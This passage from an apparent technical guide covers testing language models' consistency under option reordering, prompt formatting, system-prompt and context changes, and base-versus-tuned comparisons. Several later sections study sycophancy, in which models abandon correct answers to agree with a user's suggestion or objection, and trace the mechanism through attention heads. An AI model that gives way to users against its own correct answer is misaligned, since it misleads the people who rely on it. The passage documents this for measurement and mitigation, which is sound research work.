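| InstructGPT | 74.2% | 53.4% | 92.1% | 38.7% |

GPT-4's answer thus depended on order for about one question in seven. The minimum of 79.1% assumes the worst order on every question at once, so a random shuffle of the test should not lower the score that far. A model that always answered "A" would have a minimum of 0% and a maximum of 100%, but it would score about 20% on a random shuffle of a five-option test. Random variation between runs also widens the gap, because the minimum uses the worst result on each question and the maximum uses the best.

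Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that option order matters most when a model is uncertain which of its top two or three options is right. One of their order-sensitive questions asks what most items in retail stores are "even when they are on sale", and the leading options were "overpriced" and "expensive". They asked the models whether more than one option could be highly probable. The models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions, but this is weak evidence without the rate for questions that were not order-sensitive.

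Ok and colleagues provide better evidence by measuring the gap in probability between the top two letters in the original order. When a question whose answer flips is paired at random with one whose answer is stable, the one that flips has the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The figure is still 76% among questions the model gets wrong in every order, so the gap doesn't merely separate hard questions from easy ones.

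### Order effects in current models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on MMLU with the correct answer to every question at A, then at B, C and D. The table shows the difference in each model's accuracy between its best and worst letter, in percentage points. None of the models used a built-in thinking mode.

| Model | Direct answer | Prompt adds "Let's think step by step" |
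|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the pattern is weak for direct answers, since Qwen3 235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3 8B. Reasoning reduced the gap more reliably than size did, in five of the seven models. Turning on thinking mode reduced it further for DeepSeek-V3.2.

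Worked examples sometimes made the problem worse. Five examples with direct answers raised the gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3 1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters in the examples may be unevenly distributed. The gap also varied with the language of the test. With step-by-step reasoning, it was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese for GPT-5.2, and 2.9 in English but 29.5 in Arabic for Qwen3 32B. With about 1,400 questions per letter, chance can't explain gaps that large. Formatting failures might explain part of them, because the scoring required an exact match with the correct letter.

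Like other comparisons of accuracy, this gap does not reflect flips that cancel out. Ok and colleagues counted flips in three OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions and reran the original order.

| Model | Any change across four rotations | Change between two runs of one order | Change between two different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
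| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Most of GPT-6 Luna's 34% flip rate is sampling noise. Changing the answer order adds about 4 percentage points of disagreement for that model and almost none for the other two.

A test can also be too easy to reveal position bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites measurements that Tamba published in July 2026 on four commercial models. Tamba could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few mistakes for a bias to show. Testers who find no order effect should therefore repeat the test with harder questions.

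### Training and correcting for order

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, trained models to give the same answer when a question's options are reordered. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward. Zheng and colleagues put the options in five orders (the four rotations and the reverse), sample eight answers to each, and pool all 40. Each answer gets +1 if it is correct and −1 if not, plus another +1 if it matches the single most common choice in the pool and −1 if not. Standard RLHF and DPO do not link variants of a question in this way.

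The next table gives the average majority share over all 24 orders. A model that always answered "A" would score 25%, and random guessing would score about 35%. Zheng and colleagues label the untrained models "Base", but these models had already been instruction-tuned.

| Model and test | Before training | Standard GRPO | Permutation-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPQA | 40.0% | 55.6% | 57.2% |
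| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TinyMMLU | 68.9% | 77.9% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, GPQA | 48.2% | 63.2% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, TinyMMLU | 79.6% | 83.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3 32B, GPQA | 59.9% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 32B, TinyMMLU | 86.0% | 91.4% | 91.8% |

Standard GRPO, which treated the reordered questions as unrelated prompts, produced most of the gain in five of the six rows. Rewarding correct answers in many orders may therefore be enough to remove much of the inconsistency.

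The table also overstates the effect of training for Llama. Its "before" scores are identical to those Zheng and colleagues report elsewhere for direct answers, while its permutation-aware scores match those for step-by-step reasoning. When both versions use step-by-step reasoning, consistency rises only from 53.9% to 57.2% on GPQA and from 74.3% to 81.9% on TinyMMLU.

Order had a larger effect when Llama judged which of two responses was better. On MT-Bench, the model without permutation-aware training gave the same verdict in both orders for only 25% of pairs when it answered directly. Random choice would give 50%, so the model must often have chosen by position or letter. Reasoning raised the figure to 68%, and permutation-aware training without reasoning raised it to 86%. This bias can enter preference training when AI judges supply the preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds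 position bias in strong reward models too, and warns that RLHF could pass it on to the tuned model.

Zheng and colleagues also measured separately how changing the answers' letters and positions affected the trained Llama. On six of seven tests, the model was less consistent when only the positions changed than when only the letters did. The difference was largest on JudgeBench, where consistency was 45.5% when positions changed and 79.0% when letters changed. The researchers made this comparison only after training, so it doesn't show whether training reduced the model's preference for certain letters or for certain positions more.

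Testers can also correct for order without retraining. Ok and colleagues compared two methods on open models under forced choice. One estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides it out. The other runs each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies each option's two probabilities. On average, the accuracy gap between the best and worst letter fell from 16.7 points to 9.6 with the first method and 8.2 with the second, but only the second noticeably reduced how often answers flipped. Some of that stability came from models giving the same wrong answer in every rotation. The share of questions where this happened rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by 2.8.

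### Base models and their tuned versions

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on forced-choice questions. The tuned versions usually spread their answers more evenly across the labels. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, an even split would have required changing 14.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to another letter, compared with 6.8% for the Instruct version.

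A model's answers can split evenly and still change when the options move. Ok and colleagues measured these flips directly and found that tuned models usually flipped less than their base models. But in about one in six of the base-tuned pairs where both the flip rate and the unevenness of the split had clearly changed, the two moved in opposite directions.

Neither comparison separates the effect of preference training from that of other tuning. The tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and other models may also change their answers less often partly because they can answer more questions correctly. In Bhatt and Ivanova's study, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was more accurate than its base model on all ten datasets.

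### How FormatSpread searches for the best and worst format

A prompt's layout can change while its words stay the same. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a tool for measuring how much such layout changes affect accuracy.

FormatSpread generates prompt layouts from a grammar, a set of rules for assembling a prompt. The basic unit is a field, which has a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and the text itself. The grammar joins fields with a space, a line break or a mark such as "||". It also builds lists with items labelled by letters, numbers or Roman numerals, with or without brackets. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and field names, so only separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering can differ. Other rules exclude unnatural combinations,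 such as a line break inside each field but none between fields. The instruction and worked examples stay the same, except that an instruction to choose "A or B" becomes "I or II" if the numbering changes.

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 runs. Dividing a budget of 40,000 equally would leave 125 questions per format, and each accuracy would have a standard error of about 4 points. FormatSpread instead spends more runs on the formats that look most extreme, using a method called Thompson sampling:

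1. For each format $i$, keep count of the questions tried, $N_i$, and the correct answers, $S_i$.
2. Draw a plausible accuracy at random from $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_i+S_i,\ \beta_i+N_i-S_i)$, where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ describe the initial guess. The draws vary widely for a format with few results and settle near $S_i/N_i$ as results accumulate.
3. Run the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and update its counts.
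4. Repeat until half the budget is gone. Then spend the other half looking for the lowest accuracy in the same way, starting with the counts already collected.

The result is the spread between the best and worst formats found. With 51,200 runs, FormatSpread came within 1 point of the true spread on average, while dividing the runs equally among the formats came within 4 points.

| One worked example, 320 formats, 53 tasks | Median spread | Largest spread | Scoring |
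|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.171 | 0.876 | Most probable valid option |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.064 | 0.562 | Start of the written answer must match |

A median of 0.171 means that changing the layout could move LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy by at least 17 points on half of the tasks. Each end of this range comes from one format applied to every question, unlike the bounds in the 2023 order study. A developer could therefore get either score by choosing the format that produced it.

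The two models' figures are not directly comparable because they were scored differently. In other tests by Sclar and colleagues, scoring by matching the written text produced larger spreads than ranking the options by probability. With text matching, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% with probability ranking. The scoring difference therefore probably doesn't explain GPT-3.5's smaller spread, but confirming this would require scoring both models the same way.

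Formatting also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format about 14% of the time.

### Separators, numbering and JSON

Sclar and colleagues also changed one feature at a time. In a task that involved sorting passages into four types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Guessing would score about 25% if the four types were equally common, so with the colons the model was probably repeating a label that was rarely correct. In another task, labelling two sentences A and B instead of I and II raised accuracy from 36% to 61%.

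Across 500 random formats for each of 31 tasks, only the separator and the numbering style often had a clear effect of their own. At least two separators gave clearly different ranges of accuracy on 43% of tasks, and at least two numbering styles did so on 45%. Capital letters rarely had a consistent effect, lowering accuracy by 10 points in one task and raising it by 7 in another. Improving a format one change at a time doesn't work well. When the researchers made two changes in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as it would by chance.

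These large effects come from older models, and strict scoring may have inflated them. Hua and colleagues found much smaller swings in accuracy when an LLM judge read the written answers. Later models still react to layout, and padding the prompts lowered their scores in Brittlebench. Bhatt and Ivanova found that a model's preference for a label depends on the type of prompt. They measured this preference in one type, such as a bare question or one with worked examples, and used it to correct answers in another. Only 10% of these transfers kept at least 80% of the correction's benefit.

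Structured formats such as JSON need a separate test, because FormatSpread's grammar covers labelled fields and lists but not JSON. A tester can write the same question as plain text and as a JSON object with the fields "question" and "options". Both versions should state the required answer format, since a model may otherwise infer from a JSON prompt that it should reply in JSON. The tester should score the chosen option separately from the format of the answer, as Maiti and Chowdhury did in their tests.

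### When order or layout should change the answer

Sometimes the order of a list carries information. If a user writes "Thai, Italian or Mexican, in that order of preference", a good recommendation should change when the order does. Order also matters in search results ranked by relevance and in the steps of a procedure. Options such as "all of the above" or "both A and B" refer to other options by place or letter, so testers should leave those questions out or rewrite the references after every shuffle.

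When two options are equally good, always taking the first is a reasonable way to break the tie, so testers shouldn't count it as an error if the model's choice changes when the options are swapped. An LLM judge doesn't have to break ties if its instructions allow it to call two responses equal. Order effects are harder to interpret on opinion questions, because option order affects human respondents too.

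When a prompt asks for a particular layout, that layout is part of the task. A table and a one-sentence summary of the same report should differ in length and detail, so a consistency test can compare only the facts that both should contain. Changing the colons in a prompt doesn't change the task, so it shouldn't change the answer.

Questions about order also make good controls. The correct answer to "Which option comes first in the list?" changes with every rotation, so a model that names the same option each time is not responding to the order of the options.

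## Testing system prompts and surrounding context

A developer might reword a system prompt, open it with a role such as "You are a geography teacher", or pass along a user's guess at the answer. These edits all leave the question unchanged, but an ideal model would not respond to all three in the same way, so their effects should not be lumped together as prompt sensitivity.

| Edit | Example, placed before the Nile question | Ideal response |
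|---|---|---|
| Reword the system prompt | "Reply with the city's name only" becomes "Give just the name of the city" | The same answer in the same format |
| Add a role or background that has no bearing on the answer | "You are a geography teacher", or a page about the history of bridges | The same answer, perhaps in a different tone |
| Add a cue that points to an answer | "I think the answer is Cairo" | Khartoum, if the model knows it. If it is unsure, a credible source may sway it |

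Only the rewording produces strictly equivalent prompts. Some assigned roles, such as that of a randomly selected adult, should change the answer, and a hypothetical framing may too. A cue adds at least weak evidence, and a model that ignored all cues would also ignore an expert's correction.

### Crossing system prompts with questions

In a crossed design, the model answers every question under every system prompt, repeating each combination several times to measure sampling noise. Four system prompts, 200 questions and five repeats require 4,000 runs.

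A system prompt can change some answers in each direction or shift them all towards one answer. To tell these effects apart, testers should record the answer each run gave, not only whether it was correct. Suppose the 200 questions call for "yes" or "no", and the table compares the most common answer under each new system prompt with the one under the original.

| New system prompt | "Yes" became "no" | "No" became "yes" | Answers changed | Change in share of "yes" |
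|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 15 | 15 | 15% | 0 |
| Version B | 28 | 2 | 15% | −13 points |

Versions A and B each change 15% of the answers, but A's changes go in both directions, while B shifts answers towards "no". McNemar's test, which checks whether changes favour one direction, gives 0 for A and 22.5 for B, far above the cut-off of 3.84. Accuracy could stay the same despite B's shift, because corrected mistakes and new ones can cancel out.

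Including a system prompt that should shift the answers helps check that the test can detect a shift. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, used such prompts in a task where the model labels whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it, or leaves it undetermined. One prompt was neutral, and the other three each stressed one label. Qwen3-4B's label varied across the four prompts on 24.4% of items. The prompt that stressed uncertainty raised the share of "undetermined" labels by 16.2 percentage points and lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 75.4%. But Mistral-7B chose "supports" 4.6 points less often when the prompt stressed that label, so the shift is not always in the expected direction.

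### Rewording the system prompt

Economists now use language models to label data on a large scale, so the wording of a system prompt can affect their results. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a model to judge how far technology could automate 18,797 work tasks in 124 economies. Garg and colleagues note that agreement across models and prompts isn't enough to validate such labels, since it can reflect shared errors, so they also compared the labels with data on the technology that firms and workers use.

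Suppose a reworded system prompt changed 15% of the labels for each country. The share of tasks labelled as automatable would move by at most 15 points, and only if every change went in the same direction. The shares in the study run from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China, so a change of that size could explain only part of the gap. It could matter more for the label of a single task or the order of two countries with similar shares. A shift that affected all countries equally would cancel out in comparisons between them but would change each country's estimate.

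Rewording the system prompt made little difference to a small Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on mathematics problems from MATH-500. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the model with five paraphrased system prompts at temperature zero.

| Stage of training | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
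| Before training | 31.8% | 0.8 | 30.8% to 33.2% |
| Step 500 | 38.8% | 1.2 | 36.6% to 40.0% |
| Step 1,000 | 38.3% | 1.0 | 36.8% to 39.8% |
| Final | 40.2% | 0.7 | 39.5% to 41.4% |

The worst prompt after training scored higher than the best prompt before training, so the improvement doesn't depend on the wording. The half-point drop between steps 500 and 1,000 is too small to interpret, since changing the system prompt moved accuracy by about 3 points at either step.

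As with reworded questions, accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. With 500 problems, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point if each pair of prompts led to different results on 10% of the problems and neither prompt was better overall. The experiment also provides little evidence about preference training, because the extra training between these checkpoints rewarded correct answers and used no preference judgments.

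### Roles and irrelevant background

Researchers disagree about whether giving a model an expert role improves its answers. According to *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), some studies found better reasoning, while another found that roles in system prompts don't reliably improve factual answers. A role may still change many answers even if average accuracy stays the same.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports on four models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. SlideChat, the most stable of them, changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence framing the task varied. A single line assigning a role changed the accuracy of another of the models, Qwen3-VL, by a statistically significant amount, while paraphrasing had no detectable effect on the accuracy of any of the four.

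The most thorough recent test of irrelevant background is *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026). It used up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks and ten contexts of about 10,000 tokens, made of random pseudo-words. Each question ran twice with each context and 20 times with none. If $s_{ij}$ is the chance of a correct answer to question $i$ with context $j$, and $s_{i0}$ is the chance without any context, then

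$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij}-s_{i0},\qquad \mathrm{INS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

where $M$ is the number of contexts and $N$ the number of questions. The average of $\Delta_i$ is the change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel. Instability (INS) counts both. Zhang and colleagues also report the average loss on the 10% of questions that suffered most. Sampling noise would make both measures positive even if context had no effect, so they simulated that case by resampling the runs without context, and subtracted the result.

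| GPQA, little or no reasoning | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss on worst 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

The figures are in percentage points. For the first three models, the context mostly moved results in different directions. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, more than half of the instability came from a general improvement, although the pseudo-words contained no useful information. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between pairs of models' changes averaged zero, so testers can't assume that questions that are fragile for one model are fragile for another.

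INS may miss some of the variation, because it averages over the ten contexts first. If one context makes a question easier and another makes it harder, the two effects cancel. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

Nonsense text makes a clean test because it can't hint at the answer, but users rarely include it in prompts. Realistic background text needs the same checks as a paraphrase. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) prompts a language model to write a long, distracting document on the question's topic, without anything that would make a different answer correct. Someone should still check the document, since text on the same topic can easily reveal part of the answer.

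### Earlier conversation turns

Earlier turns in a conversation often contain information needed to answer the last message, though they may also be irrelevant. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered the last message of 180 real conversations, once with the earlier turns and once without. An LLM judge found that 44.7% of the answer pairs, weighted to represent the larger collection of conversations, differed enough to change what the user might do. Most of these differences are probably not inconsistency, because a message like "Which one would you choose?" can't be understood without the list that came before it.

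Tannenbaum also replaced the earlier turns with a summary of at most 160 words. The resulting answers were almost exactly as satisfactory as those based on the full conversation, but 30.8% differed materially from them. The summaries may have left out something important. But some answers would probably also have differed between two runs of the full conversation, and each version ran only once.

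Unrelated conversation turns give a clearer test. Zhang and colleagues put 20 other benchmark questions, with the model's answers, before each test question. For GPT-5.4, this caused more instability than adding random web pages, random tokens or pseudo-words. They suggest that the earlier questions interfere more because they resemble the test question.

A model's own earlier replies can also lower its performance. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested three models on 48 tasks, comparing prompts that kept the assistant's earlier replies with fresh prompts that left them out. In 34 of the 144 model-task combinations, the model succeeded only with the fresh prompt, and in 5 it succeeded only with the history. The effect was not statistically significant for one model, Llama 4 Scout.

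### Suggested answers

A suggested answer is meant to push in one direction, so a test should measure how far it pushes as well as how often the answer flips. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, define the gap as the lead of the model's own answer $\hat a$ over the suggested answer $x$, and the push as the part of that lead that the suggestion $s$ removes:

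$$\mathrm{gap}_0=\log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)},\qquad \mathrm{push}=\mathrm{gap}_0-\log\frac{p(\hat a\mid s)}{p(x\mid s)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of an option without the suggestion. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.70 and the suggested one 0.10, the gap is $\ln 7\approx1.9$, and a push of 2.5 puts the suggested answer ahead. With probabilities of 0.97 and 0.01, the gap is 4.6 and the same push doesn't change the answer. A model can therefore flip less often just because it was more confident to begin with. Yao and colleagues found that initial confidence explained much of the difference between base and tuned models when the suggestion came before the question.

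Part of a suggestion's effect comes from merely mentioning an option. Adding "One of the listed options is B" gives no information about which option is correct, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer is B. A test of suggestions therefore needs a control prompt that mentions the option without endorsing it.

A test of user suggestions also needs some suggestions that are right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, reduced the attention that a small Gemma model paid to the user's suggestion. This removed 75% of the wrong answers added by bad suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy added by good ones. Without that change, when the user claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong, the model still chose the user's option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% when there was no suggestion.

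### How a stated opinion reaches the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (September 2026), Chen, Ying and colleagues studied the attention heads of models that agree with a wrong answer in the prompt. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The study covers three tuned models, and the main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 heads.

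Each question appeared in three versions:

1. The plain version contains only the question, and the model correctly chooses D, helium.
2. The opinion version adds "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model switches to B, hydrogen.
3. The label-swapped version has no opinion but exchanges the letters of the two options, so that B is now helium and the correct choice.

Chen and colleagues then ran the opinion version again, but replaced one head's output at the last token with its output from the plain version. If the answer moves back towards D, that head helped to carry the opinion. They measure the effect as

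$$\bar\Delta=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's score for D minus its score for B, before it converts the scores to probabilities. If $\Delta$ is 4 in the plain version, −2 with the opinion and −1.4 after the replacement, the head's effect is $0.6/6=0.1$. An effect of 1 would restore the original preference completely.

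They did the same with the label-swapped version. Heads in the later layers mattered in both cases, so they probably retrieve whatever answer the model is about to give. Some heads in earlier layers mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. In a test limited to questions on which the opinion had already changed the answer, replacing the outputs of the four strongest early heads reduced the share of answers that followed the opinion from 100% to 13.5%. At least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed the answer on 32.8% of all the questions that the model reliably answered correctly.

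The same heads were largely present in the base model.

| Llama 3.1 8B, base and Instruct | Early heads, which carry the opinion | Late heads, which retrieve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads among the ten strongest in both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between the two models' effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, tuned model | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| Average effect in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |

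The strongest early heads had about 2.3 times as much effect after tuning as before. This ratio may be too high, because Chen and colleagues chose the ten heads for their strength in the tuned model, which favours heads whose effect had grown. A regression across all the early heads gives a factor of 1.33. The prompt format also differed, since the tuned model kept its chat template and the base model received plain text.

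$\bar\Delta$ is a share of the total change that the opinion causes, so a larger value doesn't mean that the tuned model is more easily swayed. Yao and colleagues measured the total change in the same pair of models and found that it stayed within roughly the same range after tuning. Both results can be true if these heads account for a larger share of a similar total.

### What the mechanism study shows about preference training

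The comparison is good evidence that pretraining produces most of the mechanism for following a stated opinion. It can't show whether preference training strengthened that mechanism, because Meta tuned the Instruct model with several rounds of both SFT and DPO, and Chen and colleagues compared only the models before and after all of that tuning.

SFT alone can make a base model follow cues in a chat. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue. In chat format, the resulting model followed cues at least as often as a model with full SFT.

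Preference training can also change how often a model gives way when a user objects to its answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo-3-7B abandoned a correct answer after objections such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. In about half of the DPO data, a large Qwen model had written the preferred answers and a small one the rejected answers. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 35%, and reversing the preferences gave 0.6%, so whether the rate rises or falls depends on the data. DPO slightly lowered the rate in another model, Tülu-3-8B.

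These results don't show what DPO does to the early heads in Chen and colleagues' study. An objection that doesn't suggest an alternative seems to work through a mostly different set of heads, with only four of the ten strongest in common.

### What a base model can do with a preface

A chat model follows a system prompt because training has taught it to treat text in a certain part of the chat template as the developer's instructions. A base model has had no such training, so it only continues the text. It may continue "You are a careful assistant. Answer with one letter." and a question with a single letter or with more instructions.

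A plain-text preface can still set the topic, show the answer format through examples, or supply background and cues. Testers can reword the preface and measure how the probabilities of the answer options change. "The following exam questions are shown with their correct answers" suits a base model better than a command, because it describes a document in which the right answer is a likely continuation.

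A preface to a base model's prompt doesn't carry the authority of a system prompt. If the preface asks for English and a later line asks for French, a tuned model may have learned whose instruction takes priority, but a base model has only two conflicting pieces of text. A base model also has no fixed convention for who "I" and "you" are, so Chen and colleagues replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)" for the base model, and used the same wording for the tuned model in that comparison.

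Formatting the preface as a chat also affects the results. Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary dialogue turns before each question and compared them with the same texts written as question-and-answer pairs without chat roles. On questions that the Llama base model answered correctly after either preface, a cue changed 46% of its answers after the chat turns and none after the plain pairs. A change of format can therefore be mistaken for a difference in how easily a cue changes a model's answers, including when comparing a base model with its tuned version.

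## Setting up a fair comparison with the base model

To find out whether preference training changes consistency, testers can give a tuned model and its base model the same sets of equivalent prompts and compare the results. The theory of RLHF and DPO doesn't predict which model will be more consistent.

### What the training objective predicts

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. Dividing the formula that Rafailov and colleagues give for the ideal trained model's probability of A by the same formula for B cancels $Z(x)$, and taking logarithms gives

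$$\log\frac{\pi_r(A\mid x)}{\pi_r(B\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}$$

Training thus adds the reward difference, divided by $\beta$, to the log-odds of A. For simplicity, the examples below use the base model as the reference model instead of the SFT model.

Suppose the base model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under another. Its log-odds are +0.20 and −0.20, so the most probable answer changes.

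| Change to the log-odds | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.55 | 0.45 | The answer flips |
| Add 2 under both wordings | 0.90 | 0.86 | The flip disappears |
| Triple them | 0.65 | 0.35 | The gap widens |
| Add 2 under wording 1, subtract 2 under wording 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | The answers are nearly opposite |

Adding 2 to both represents a reward that is higher for A by the same margin under either wording. Tripling is a simple way to represent sharpening, in which a model's existing preferences get stronger. The formula produces sharpening if the reward is higher for answers that were already likely. Human raters tend to favour such answers even when the alternatives are equally correct, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). That paper also notes that some models give answers that are too varied, so sharpening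 isn't guaranteed. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a similar effect for reinforcement learning, where the correct answers that were most likely at the start gain the most.

The reward needs to depend only slightly on the wording to produce the last row. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that the ideal model greatly exaggerates majority preferences. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, a model that started at 50–50 ends up giving that answer 99.9999% of the time. By the same calculation, a shift of 2 requires only 55% of raters to prefer A. If 55% prefer it under one wording and 45% under the other, the result is the last row of the table. The paper gives the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1, and smaller values exaggerate preferences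 further. Real training rarely reaches this ideal, so actual shifts are probably smaller.

### How measures can disagree about the same models

Now suppose the base model gives A probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, and tuning triples the log-odds.

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model | Apparent effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip of the most probable answer | No | No | None |
| Gap in the probability of A | 0.10 | 0.005 | Much less sensitive |
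| Gap in the log-odds of A | 1.21 | 3.63 | Three times as sensitive |

All three results are correct. Someone who samples answers from the tuned model will almost always get A under both wordings, so the probability gap best describes what they see. The log-odds gap shows how far the wording moves the model's internal preference. POSIX also uses logarithms, but it compares the probabilities of the answers the model wrote, so it would fall in this example if the model wrote A both times.

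Pure sharpening multiplies log-odds by a positive number, which never changes which of two answers is more probable. It therefore does not affect flip rates under forced choice, so they are useful alongside the other two measures. Testers should choose the main measure before they see the results.

### The chat template

If the tuned model gets a chat template and the base model gets plain text, as is usual, the models differ in prompt as well as weights. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), for example, gave tuned models a direct question, inside a template if they had one, and gave base models a statement to complete.

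In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) separated the two effects in eight pairs of models. Each pair answered ten prompts that invited the model to talk about itself, and each prompt was repeated ten times. An LLM judge recorded whether each answer contained a disclaimer ("I'm just an AI") or claimed some experience ("I feel").

| Answers containing | Base model, plain text | Tuned model, plain text | Tuned model, chat template |
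|---|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| A claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

With plain text, the tuned models claimed experience almost three times as often as the base models, but they almost never did with the template. The plain-text comparison isolates the change in the weights, and the template comparison is closer to what users see.

A consistency test should therefore use identical plain prompts for its main comparison. *LLM DNA* (2025) also recommends this, after finding that a method for detecting related models was 1 to 3 points more accurate without templates. However, plain text may be unfamiliar to a tuned model, making it perform worse than it does in normal use. But *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that applying the chat template lowered the accuracy of all six models on a sample of 200 mathematics questions.

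Testers should report results for each model in its best format as well as in a format shared by both models. They should pick the best format by its accuracy on separate questions, since picking it by consistency would favour whichever model had more formats to choose from. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) compares base and tuned Qwen2.5 models with plain prompts, then repeats the comparison with the chat template. The tuned model did better at every size in both comparisons, but the template greatly increased one of the scores for two of the tuned models, so the size of the effect depends on the format.

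### Worked examples in the prompt

A base model often needs a few worked examples to see that it should answer a question. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that such examples can change which model wins. They tested eight pairs on GSM8K and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts was correct. Four of the pairs were:

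| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

The base model led in seven of the eight pairs without examples and in four with them. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, adding one example changed the leader in three pairs, to the tuned model in one and to the base model in two.

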